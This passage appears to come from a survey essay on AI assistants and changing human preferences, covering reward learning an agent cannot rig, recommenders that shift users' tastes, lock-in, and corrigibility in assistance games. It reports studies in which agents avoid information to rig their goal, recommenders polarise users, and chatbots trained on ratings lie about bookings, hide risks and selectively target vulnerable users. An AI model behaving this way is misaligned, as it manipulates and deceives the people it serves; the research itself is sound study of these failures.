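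Two of the paper's other examples suggest that no formula of this kind will work in every case. In one, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he would hate now but demand once he believed them. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the couch. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her in future even when she is tired. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. Yet Carroll and colleagues gave the two cases the same actions, transitions and rewards, so any rule that uses only those must treat Bob and Diana alike. Distinguishing the cases requires a judgment about which changes are legitimate, which the next section discusses.

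### Learning that the learner cannot rig

A designer might try to prevent manipulation by controlling how the AI learns its goal. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) set out two conditions that the learning process could meet.

A learning process ρ gives each reward function R a probability, based on the full history h of what the AI did and observed. The process is *uninfluenceable* if

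P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The sum runs over the environments μ the AI might be in, ξ is its prior over them, and η is a fixed rule that gives the right reward function for each one. The AI's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but not which μ it is in, so it can't control which reward function is right. The basic assistance game satisfies this condition because θ is fixed before play begins.

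Being *unriggable* is a weaker condition. It requires only that the reward function the AI learns, averaged over all possible outcomes, is the same whatever policy it follows.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker is the easier goal to achieve well and scores 10, while being a doctor scores 1.

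- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer reveals something already settled.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child asks the mother.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half either way. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of whom to ask decides the goal.

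Making a process unriggable does little to protect it from manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be given the opposite goal. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent swaps the goals because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as an uninfluenceable one over a large enough set of environments. For the parents with independent answers, though, the matching uninfluenceable process includes unintended reward functions, such as 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

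They also trained agents on a small grid where the goal was to become either a banker or a doctor. Money for the banker was on one side, a stethoscope for the doctor was on the other, and there was a parent at each end. Each move reduced the score by 0.1. When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money. The learning process treated the two goals as equally likely until the agent asked a parent. The money was worth 10 under the banker's reward function, so taking it without asking had an expected score of 5, or 4.9 after one move. Under the doctor's reward function, the same behaviour scored −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

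That agent was formally uncertain about its reward, and this uncertainty gave it a reason never to ask the parent. The theorem that free information can't lower expected payoff doesn't apply, because the parent's answer would have set the agent's goal instead of revealing it.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the AI's goal by a counterfactual. An AI told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written had nobody turned the AI on, the AI gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. On the grid, the agent with this kind of goal treated the mother's answer as correct whether or not it visited her. When the parents' answers were independent, this agent scored 5.0, while the ordinary agent asked the nearer parent and averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard.

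### Room for teaching

Suppose a kitchen machine must learn what a woman will want in a year, and it can give her coffee-tasting lessons. She has a 70% chance of coming to prefer dark roasts with the lessons and a 20% chance without them. The machine's actions change what it expects to learn, so the learning process is riggable. It would be just as riggable if the machine got the same result by flattering her whenever she chose a dark roast, because riggability depends on whether the machine's actions change that expectation, not on how they do so.

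Teaching a person can still be acceptable if it only helps her discover what she would have liked all along, as in Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit. The target is then a fixed fact about her, and the lessons are a way of finding it out. But people also acquire tastes and commitments they didn't already have, such as a love of difficult music. To allow for those, a designer could set the target as what she would want after a year with a good teacher. The machine couldn't rig that target, but someone would have to define a good teacher before the machine started work.

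A target based on what she would have wanted without the machine includes her religious conversion only if she would have converted anyway. It excludes any change the machine caused, even if she says she is glad of it. This target is close to the natural shifts reward and has the same limitation.

Making an AI's target uninfluenceable also conflicts directly with letting people correct it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If people can revise the target, the AI can influence the revision by influencing them. An uninfluenceable target removes that opportunity, but people must get it right in advance.

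An uninfluenceable target doesn't protect the woman herself either. The machine can't change what she initially preferred, so her initial preferences are an uninfluenceable target, but maximising initial reward is what made Derek a poet. A designer could even write the real-time reward as one permanent rule that scores every cup by what she thinks of it at the time and adds up the scores. The machine can't change that rule, so it has no goal to rig, but it will still serve her syrup.

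### Recommenders that move their users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found these incentives at work in simulations of users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. At each step, a recommender offered a list of items and the user chose one. A recommender trained for long-run engagement made users' preferences converge on a single point. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. When recommendations were random, which the paper treats as an approximation to having no recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

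The paper compares how much users value their chosen items under the preferences the recommender gave them and under a "safe" set, such as the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The difference is the size of the shift. In the kitchen, if plain coffee is the safe taste, each syrupy cup after the first is worth 3 by the new taste and −1 by the old, a difference of 4, so nine cups add up to a shift of 36. In the paper's evaluation, the long-run recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalized for causing such shifts.

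*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar result for political posts. The simulated users could become more polarised, and a standard learning algorithm learned to polarise them to get more clicks. Both studies show that ordinary training will find and use a way to change people's preferences if one exists. But the researchers decided how the simulated people would respond, so the studies can't show how easily real people's preferences change.

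*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps in place of a penalty. One limits how far a person's preferences may move in a single step from where a baseline policy would have left them, and another limits the total over the whole period. This would keep the woman from acquiring a sweet tooth overnight. But a machine that gained from the change would still have a reason to shift her preferences as far as the caps allowed, and the caps would count a change caused by tasting lessons the same as an equal change caused by flattery.

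### Language models that learn to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on its latest conversations. The four settings were therapy-like talk, travel booking, advice about a risky action, and political questions.

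The model almost always behaved acceptably at first, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement, and claimed that failed bookings had gone through. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it tended to enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. This is the closest of the four to the syrup example, because the chatbot raised its later ratings by changing what the user did and felt.

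In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then had most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved well with everyone else. This training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

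These users were also simulated, by models told what to reward. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment gives clearer evidence of AIs learning to win approval than of lasting changes in anyone's values. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to be informative.

### What real users show so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, but finds limited evidence on how much more manipulative AI will become. It cites one estimate that a tenfold increase in training computation raises persuasiveness by about 1.8 percentage points.

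In one experiment, a month of daily AI use changed whether people preferred to discuss personal issues with an AI or a human. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compares people who talked with an AI about personal matters, about anything they liked, or about impersonal topics. Over 28 days, the share who said they preferred an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the open-ended group, but fell slightly from 20.2% to 19.0% in the impersonal group. The differences between groups remained after the researchers adjusted for the different starting points.

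Using AI can change what people want from it, even without any sign that the model was trying to cause this. Some people whose preferences changed may simply have found that the conversations helped, which would be more like trying coffee for the first time than being manipulated. A change in whom someone prefers to confide in is also much smaller than a religious conversion, though an AI that maximised its own use would have an incentive to encourage it.

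*PRISM-X* (2026) suggests that people's preferences about AI are stable. It followed up with people who had written down in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92.0% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with something they wrote themselves, and a broad statement can remain accurate even after more specific preferences have changed considerably, but the result is hard to reconcile with rapid, wholesale change.

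Commercial pressure may also be weaker than Williams and colleagues' experiment suggests. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked with chatbots based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before making decisions. The study concludes that current models aren't sycophantic enough to polarise people's choices. If anything, participants disliked a version made more sycophantic. But these results are averages, and the model that targeted 2% of its users would also have looked harmless on average.

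### When people and models learn from each other

Preferences could also become locked in without any AI gaining from it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn people's beliefs and values, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident in them.

In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity from their own noisy observations. The AI also takes in every person's current belief, discounting its precision (one divided by its variance) by a factor λ₁, and each person takes in the AI's belief, discounted by λ₂. Nobody accounts for the AI's belief already containing their own, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

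If a person's precision is h, the AI gains (N − 1)λ₁h from all of them together, and each person then gets λ₂ times that back. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies old confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that if this number is at most 1, beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, the group becomes certain of something false, with probability 1. With 100 people, it is enough for the people and the AI each to give the other's beliefs slightly more than a tenth of the weight they claim. With weights of 0.2, old confidence quadruples on every trip. (Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger crowd, so a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in.)

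This is a serious problem for an assistant that relies on uncertainty. It listens to everyone and changes its estimate whenever they change theirs, as an open assistant should. But because it treats echoes of its own opinion as independent evidence, it becomes certain far faster than the evidence warrants and loses its reason to defer. It could reduce this double counting by allowing for its own influence on what people tell it. The model describes estimates of a quantity with a true value, so it fits factual beliefs better than preferences, unless preferences also have some fixed truth behind them.

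Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on one of four contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, they consulted an "authority" that had formed its view by reading theirs. On every question, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In the most detailed example, the agents' views were spread across both sides at the start and tightly bunched after 200 rounds. The agents received no new evidence from the world, which would make convergence easier than it is for people.

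The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues extracted the ideas about morality, politics or religion from users' messages and measured how varied those ideas were. Over time, the ideas became less varied in GPT-4 conversations but more varied in GPT-3.5 conversations. By the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates the researchers could test, as the hypothesis predicts.

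Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between users and for the passage of time. Variety was lower after updates in all six versions of this analysis, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the one in the main version narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). A user who raises fewer topics with a chatbot hasn't necessarily changed her values, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials on their own chatbots, or that outside researchers could give volunteers a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

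## Which preferences an assistant should serve

An assistant could avoid influencing a person's preferences, track every change in them perfectly, and still not know what to do for her. Suppose that the woman in the kitchen, soon after joining the community that abstains from coffee, tells the machine never to make her coffee again, even if she orders it to, and then orders a cup three years later.

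By the values she held when she gave the instruction, that cup is worth −3. By the values she holds now, it is worth 1. If the machine gives her earlier values a weight of w and her present values a weight of 1 − w, it scores the cup at

−3w + (1 − w) = 1 − 4w

and should pour only if w is below 1/4. A machine that sets w at 20% pours the coffee, and one that sets it at 30% refuses. Yet the two machines can agree on every fact about her, including everything she will ever say or do. Each observation is then equally probable whatever w is, so Bayes' rule leaves any prior over w exactly where it started. She can tell the machine that only her present wishes count, but three years ago she told it the opposite, and it would need w to decide which statement to follow.

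The scale of the two numbers is also uncertain. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book on making decisions when one's values may change, Pettigrew (2018) notes that doubling all of someone's utilities represents the same attitudes just as well. He adds that some philosophers doubt that utilities can be compared between a person's earlier and later selves. If the machine with a weight of 20% doubled her earlier utilities, the cup would be worth −6 by her old values, and that machine would refuse too.

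Her instruction also conflicts with openness to correction. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI can commit itself to a plan more credibly than a person can, but only if the person can't switch it off. To keep the promise it made her when she joined the community, the machine would have to resist her now that she wants coffee.

Designers therefore have to choose whether the machine should serve what a person wants now, what she will come to want, what she would want on reflection, or what she wants her preferences to become.

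### What she wants now

If the woman has left the community after a year of reading and argument, pouring the coffee seems right. She is the one who will drink it, and she no longer accepts the reason for the instruction. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) considers a theory on which people should choose the plan that best fits their present preferences and then follow it exactly. He objects that someone with a plan for her whole life could never form new preferences and act on them, and he doesn't see why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

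Here θ stands for θ_t, her current preference. As in the models of drift, the machine always has some reason to let her decide, though perhaps a very small one. Current preferences are therefore the easiest target to combine with openness to value change.

But suppose she hasn't left. She has walked past a café, wants coffee for the next half hour, and by noon would regret having drunk it. Pettigrew describes the same pattern in someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media. Before logging on, this person ranks five minutes first, not logging on second and thirty minutes last. Once logged on, he wants thirty minutes, and after logging off he returns to his original ranking. An assistant that always served his latest preference would let him stay on for thirty minutes, which he ranks last both before and after.

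Economists have studied such conflicts since Thomas Schelling wrote about self-control in 1978. Carroll and colleagues note that this literature deals with problems such as smoking, where it is usually clear which preference should prevail. A delay would often distinguish the two cases in the kitchen. If the machine waited a day before obeying, the craving would pass, while a woman who had really left the community would miss only one cup.

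Delay doesn't help with an example of Derek Parfit's that Pettigrew retells. Pyotr, a young Russian count and a socialist, signs a document that will give the peasants the estates he is due to inherit. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, because the older man is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one she made the promise to, and so can't release her from it.

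Many people will agree that Anna should hold Pyotr to the document, but this may be partly because it gives the land to the peasants. If it had left the land to his favourite gambling club, the case for holding him to it would look much weaker. The woman's coffee affects almost nobody else, so Anna's example gives less support to a machine that refuses her.

People's present preferences also cover their future, which makes those preferences a poor guide to long-term decisions. In one of Pettigrew's cases, a young man, Erik, can pay £50 now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. An assistant that judged everything by his present tastes might buy it. On the day the woman joined the community, the same kind of assistant might have prevented her later return to coffee, because drinking it went against her values at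 the time.

According to Rohin Shah's summary, Russell's *Human Compatible* asks whether an AI should optimise for people's current preferences even if it can predict that they will change. The book adds that a person's experiencing self and remembering self may disagree, so even her preferences about a single afternoon may not give the AI one target.

### What she will come to want

Erik's assistant should probably consider the preferences of the ninety-year-old who would be on the ride. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once joked that he didn't want to learn to like it because then he would eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because his present dislike is no reason to avoid broccoli he would enjoy later. In cases like these, Pettigrew is willing to judge each moment by what the person will enjoy at the time.

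Pettigrew thinks it is a mistake to judge a decision only by a person's later values when the decision changes their deeper values. In his example, Aneri is choosing between working as a police officer and as a conservation officer. By her present values, police work is worth 2 and conservation work 6. But people who join the police tend to become more conformist, and by the values she would have then, police work would be worth 18. If only her later values count, she should join the police. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to abandon what one cares about. By the same reasoning, someone in an oppressive society might do better to learn to like the oppression than to fight it.

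Later approval is also easy to produce. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man who is firmly against having a child into adopting one. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad of it. The government's methods pass the test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which is whether people approve by their own standards. But the man approves only because his values changed, so in later work on nudging Pettigrew looks for a replacement for this test.

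*Constructive Alignment* includes a similar test among its conditions for AI. The test is whether a person would support the whole course of events, judging by θ_T, her preferences at a chosen final time T. For the woman who gave up coffee, the result depends on T, because after one year she would thank the machine for refusing her, and after four she would resent it. The paper mentions alternatives, such as requiring her endorsement over a period or discounting later regret, but a designer would still have to choose the period or the discount.

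Under this target, θ has to represent preferences that don't exist yet and that the person may be unable to describe. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches someone something she couldn't have learned any other way and changes her core preferences. Paul (2019) compares this to an invitation to become a vampire. Other vampires can tell you they are delighted, but you can't know what it is like until you become one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as a more ordinary example.

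Uncertainty about future preferences therefore gives a machine little reason to ask about them now. Suppose that when the woman makes her vow, the machine assigns a 90% probability to her leaving the community within three years. She would defend the vow just as sincerely whether or not she was going to leave, so the machine learns almost nothing from her answer about what she will want, and Δ is close to zero. The machine has a reason to keep coffee available. But if it uses her later values to decide even whether to serve her coffee today, it also has a reason to ignore her vow from the first day.

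Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which a person decides by a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities. With the numbers above, Aneri should join the police only if her future self's weight is above (6 − 2)/(18 − 2), or 1/4. He suggests giving less weight to selves whose relevant values are further from the person's present ones. He applies this to Fernando, who can make a binding decision to give 10% of his pension to charity but knows that he will later prefer to leave the money to his children. The more strongly the older Fernando objects, the further his values are from the present Fernando's, and the less weight he gets.

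This is a reasonable way for Fernando to stay true to himself, but it would be risky in an assistant that can take irreversible actions. The larger a future change of values, the less such an assistant would do now to leave room for it. The new values would get more weight once they were the present ones, but by then the assistant might already have done something irreversible, such as signing the contract.

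### What she would want on reflection

People's earlier and later selves both make mistakes, so a machine might instead aim at what the woman would want if she knew the facts and had time to think. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, regard this as a partial solution. It works well when her preferences change because she learns something. If she gave up coffee because of a false report about her heart, the machine can tell her the truth and expect her to want coffee again. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if her preferences change through drift, an act of will or a deep transformation, the new ones are no more informed or rational than the old ones. More facts wouldn't settle whether she should belong to the community.

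There may also be many ways to reflect. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that definitions of idealised preferences usually require full information, rational thought, enough time and no pressure, and that these requirements are themselves preferences about how to form preferences. It adds that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. The woman may trust prayer more than calm argument, and the two could lead her to different conclusions. If a machine always chose calm argument, it would favour one side of the question she was trying to answer.

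With this target, θ stands for the result of a process that may never take place, so her actual behaviour is only indirect evidence of θ. Suppose the machine is 95% sure that she would favour abstaining if she reflected properly. It also puts the chance that she would leave the community at 90% if reflection favoured leaving, and at 30% if reflection favoured abstaining, since she might leave out of boredom or to please her friends. When she leaves, the odds that reflection favours abstaining fall from 19:1 to about 6:1. The machine is still 86% sure that she would want it to refuse her, so it refuses.

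The main danger of aiming at reflective preferences is that a machine can use them to overrule a person's real change of values in her name. If reflection would always lead her to the same result, θ is also fixed again. The machine's uncertainty about θ can then collapse as before, and Yudkowsky's argument applies in full.

The machine might also be trying to learn preferences that the person doesn't have. The basic assistance game assumes that she knows θ, the parameters of her reward function, but people often have clear preferences only about situations they are used to. Suppose she tells the machine that she most wants peace and quiet, and says yes when it asks if she is sure. A machine that assumes she knows her own reward function could take this as settled and start turning visitors away. One that treats her answer as covering only familiar situations would ask about unfamiliar ones,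 such as a month without visitors.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. In their model, a person judges her options by several standards, weighs those judgments against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The woman may never have compared loyalty to a promise with the pleasure of coffee. If she first compares them when the machine asks, the question helps create the preference, and how the machine asks may affect her answer.

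*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies a practical form of this problem in people's moral judgments about who should receive a donated kidney, which vary over time. Someone who answers the same case differently on two occasions may not have formed a stable view yet. The paper suggests that an AI should then keep presenting cases and wait for a well-formed preference. But the person may think each case deserves fresh and complex deliberation. The AI could then follow her current preferences while showing her where they are inconsistent.

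Constructed preferences can give an assistant a better reason to defer than hidden ones. If the woman hasn't yet decided how much her promise matters, the assistant can't find out by watching her, and she has to work it out herself. But an assistant that could predict her decision could skip the question, unless her making the decision matters in its own right. And once she has decided, the assistant can learn her preference like any other.

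### How she wants her preferences to change

People also have preferences about their own preferences. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and can't see the point of jokes, but would like to care about frivolity a little more. Giang expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he wants, would make him more like her. An assistant that served only his present tastes would keep him away from her.

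Russell suggests that such *meta-preferences* could solve the problem of changing preferences. In Shah's account, the AI would learn which ways of changing preferences people find acceptable. It could then distinguish between cases that otherwise look identical, such as tasting lessons and flattery that leave the woman with the same new taste.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. The paper distinguishes disliking a preference from wanting to lose it, since people may be happy to keep a guilty pleasure. But it accepts that meta-preferences can change too, for example because of a chronic illness.

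Pettigrew thinks this is a serious difficulty. Someone who becomes a parent may come to prefer family life and to approve of that preference, so both levels change. Appealing to a third level starts a regress. He also sees no reason to give the higher level priority. When someone's wants conflict with the wants she would like to have, she can restore consistency by changing either.

Suppose that when the woman made her vow, she told the machine to respect any change of heart that came through prayer or talks with the elders, but not one that came from outsiders' books. Three years later, such books persuade her to leave, and she now thinks her old rule served to protect the community from criticism. Her change of heart doesn't count under that rule, but it does by her present standards, by which the rule was a mistake.

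Here θ has to represent a rule about which changes in the human's preferences are acceptable. Uncertainty about this rule gives the machine a reason to ask her about it. Once the machine has learned the rule, it will follow every change the rule allows and resist all others, however long they last. Letting her revise the rule would require another rule about which revisions are acceptable, and the last rule is always fixed, as it was in the models of drift.

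A designer might therefore look for a standard of legitimacy that doesn't depend on the person's approval at any particular time. One proposed standard is how far she directed the change herself. By that standard, her departure looks legitimate if she chose the books, took her time, heard replies and could have gone back. It looks much less legitimate if the machine hid the elders' letters and chose the books for her. An assistant can fail by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones.

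But self-determination comes in degrees, and every choice of books has some outside cause. A machine that judges whether people's changes are legitimate could also dismiss any change to avoid following it. It is safer to apply the standard to the machine's own influence on her than to require her new values to meet it before the machine obeys them. The standard would then forbid the machine to hide the letters but would not give it a reason to refuse her coffee.

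Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that an assistant should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, as people collectively define it, and not with a person's preferences. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone values, helps her make hard choices well but leaves them to her, and lets her values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It still has to learn what she wants, but how it should help her is a separate question.

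This is probably the most promising approach to the woman's case. A good human assistant might remind her of the vow, wait a day and then pour the coffee, however much weight philosophers would give her earlier self. But the assistant would do this because its role required it, even if it were certain about her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also limit the changes an assistant must allow to those that happen in "normatively acceptable" ways, so the people who define the role would still have to decide which ways are legitimate.

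### New generations

A society's values can change even if nobody in it ever changes her mind. Suppose 60% of a country's people think that coffee is wrong. Each year, 2% of the population, a representative sample, dies, and the same number of young people take their place, of whom only 30% object to coffee. After t years, the share who object is

30% + 30% × 0.98^t

which falls below half after 21 years. Everyone has kept the values they started with, so an AI that tracked each person perfectly would find no change in anyone.

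None of the four targets, as stated, covers this case. The young people never held the old values, so they made no earlier vows that might bind them. The older people may have firm views about how the country's values should change, but these are preferences about other people's values. If the old majority had instructed an AI to enforce abstinence permanently, the newcomers would be more like the peasants on Pyotr's estates than like Pyotr.

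The usual mathematics of collective choice assumes that the list of people is already settled. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about an AI that serves n people. If the people share the same beliefs, they and the AI all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

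with fixed weights. Someone born after the designers drew up the list has no term in the sum. An AI could know every value in it exactly and still count the wishes of the next generation only as far as the people on the list cared about them.

Including future people brings back the choice between manipulation and lock-in. Their values will depend partly on their upbringing, which an AI could affect by running schools or choosing children's stories. An AI that scored the future by the values people would then have would gain by raising a generation that was easy to please, while one that used the values of people alive now would gain by raising children to share those values.

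Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the single sum with many AI systems, each following norms that the people affected could agree on. This avoids assigning each person a weight, but people who haven't been born can't take part in the agreement. For them, today's norms are like the vow the woman made three years earlier, except that somebody else made it. They will be able to reject those norms only if the AI systems still let people change them.

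## How far the models describe assistants that have been built

The argument for deference applies to an assistant only if it keeps track of the different things its user might want and considers what it could still learn. Few working assistants do this, but one that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft does. The language models that most people use are trained differently, in a way that produces a single estimate of what people like.

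### A builder that can't see the plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game in which it helps a human player build a house, but only the player can see the plan. The two move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, placing and breaking blocks. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

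No computer could store a probability for every plan, so the assistant's neural network estimates how likely each of ten block types is at each position. These estimates are enough to calculate expected rewards because the game scores each block separately. The network also predicts the player's next action. The assistant chooses its own action by searching through possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess. Each imagined action by the player changes the imagined estimate of the plan, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting.

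Uncertainty gives this assistant a reason not to place a block. If a block has probability p of being right, placing it has an expected immediate reward of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. A standard training method that had to learn to predict and act at the same time produced an assistant that built almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero built about 27% of each house for a simulated player and reduced the player's own building actions from 200 to 158.

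Sixteen people then tried AssistanceZero. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections: after a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others itself.

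This is good evidence that uncertainty about θ can make a working system open to correction. But the game has no off switch, and a wrong block is easy to remove. The result also depends on the assistant and player sharing a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding one version only for its own blocks, and warn that such an assistant might gain by stopping the player from acting.

The experiments also cast doubt on the off-switch game's assumption that humans are noisily rational. Simulated players who chose their actions mainly for reward predicted real people's actions poorly, and assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with simulated players that combined imitation of real people with planning.

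Laidlaw and colleagues' game selects one house plan at the start and keeps it for up to 1,500 steps, whereas Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences differ from round to round. If a player decided halfway through that she wanted a flat roof, the assistant would probably take the first roof block she broke as a sign that she had wanted one all along. It might still respond quickly, because people rarely break blocks they want. The study didn't test this, because no participant received a new plan partway through a house.

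### Corrigible for one move

Planning under uncertainty usually takes a lot of computation. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of assistance games that a robot can solve exactly after one round of reasoning about the human. They call the resulting robot *corrigible*, meaning that the human can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed beforehand.

In one example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants the low shape, but the robot assigns this goal only a 20% probability. She puts her block at the side.

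A robot that assumes she is building as if she were alone expects this move every time from someone who wants the low shape and half the time from someone who wants the tall one. Its probability for the low shape rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been sure she wanted the tall shape and completed it, so no move gets her the low shape she wants.

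Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person it is helping chooses her move partly to inform it. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because that would leave no doubt about her goal. When she puts it at the side instead, the robot infers that she wants the low shape and puts its own block there too. If she is perfectly rational, this works even when the robot initially gave the low shape a probability of 1%.

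The guarantee assumes that every goal has its own signal, that signalling does not make the task go worse, and that the human is close to perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the guarantee by calculation in the block example, without human participants.

Under these conditions, her move leaves the robot certain of her goal. She can correct any wrong first guess, but once the robot gives her goal a probability of exactly 1, nothing she does later can lower it. In a longer task, the robot wouldn't adapt if she changed her mind from the second round onwards. Allowing her to correct its first guess is also a much weaker property than accepting shutdown, which the example doesn't involve.

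### Learning the reward first

Developers usually train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two main steps. First, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives higher scores to the kinds of answer people chose. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

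Rohin Shah and colleagues compared reward learning with assistance games in a 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In reward learning, the AI first learns a reward function and then acts on it. In an assistance game, it does both at once, so it can plan around what it has yet to learn. Suppose a woman is on her way home, and the AI in her kitchen doesn't know whether she will want coffee or tea. A reward-learning AI that has finished learning makes the drink she is more likely to want, while an AI in an assistance game can boil the water, which both drinks need, and ask her when she arrives.

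Some early ideas about alignment took the first approach to an extreme. The retrospective *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* describes a naive plan to infer human values from a huge database of behaviour and then train an AI to maximise them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' CIRL game was partly a response to that plan's problems.

In standard RLHF, the reward model is a fixed estimate. Developers keep the scores that best fit the comparisons and don't record how plausible the alternatives were, so the language model has no posterior from which to calculate Δ. Laidlaw and colleagues add that training on ratings of single answers discourages clarifying questions, because their benefits come later in the conversation.

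Chatbots ask questions and change course when users object, and they may form some implicit estimate of what a user means. But training can directly encourage them to ask questions and change course, so we can't use the argument from uncertainty to predict when they will stop. A chatbot trained to ask could keep asking after it is no longer uncertain, or it could fail to ask in situations unlike those in training.

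Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in assistance games, but they haven't built this yet. Chat messages would be the moves, and a written description of the user's task would replace θ. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. In their outline, each simulated user would keep the same task for the whole conversation.

### Retraining on old and new ratings

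Once trained, a reward model stays the same when people's preferences change. The assistant can adapt to the change only through retraining, new instructions or a memory of earlier conversations.

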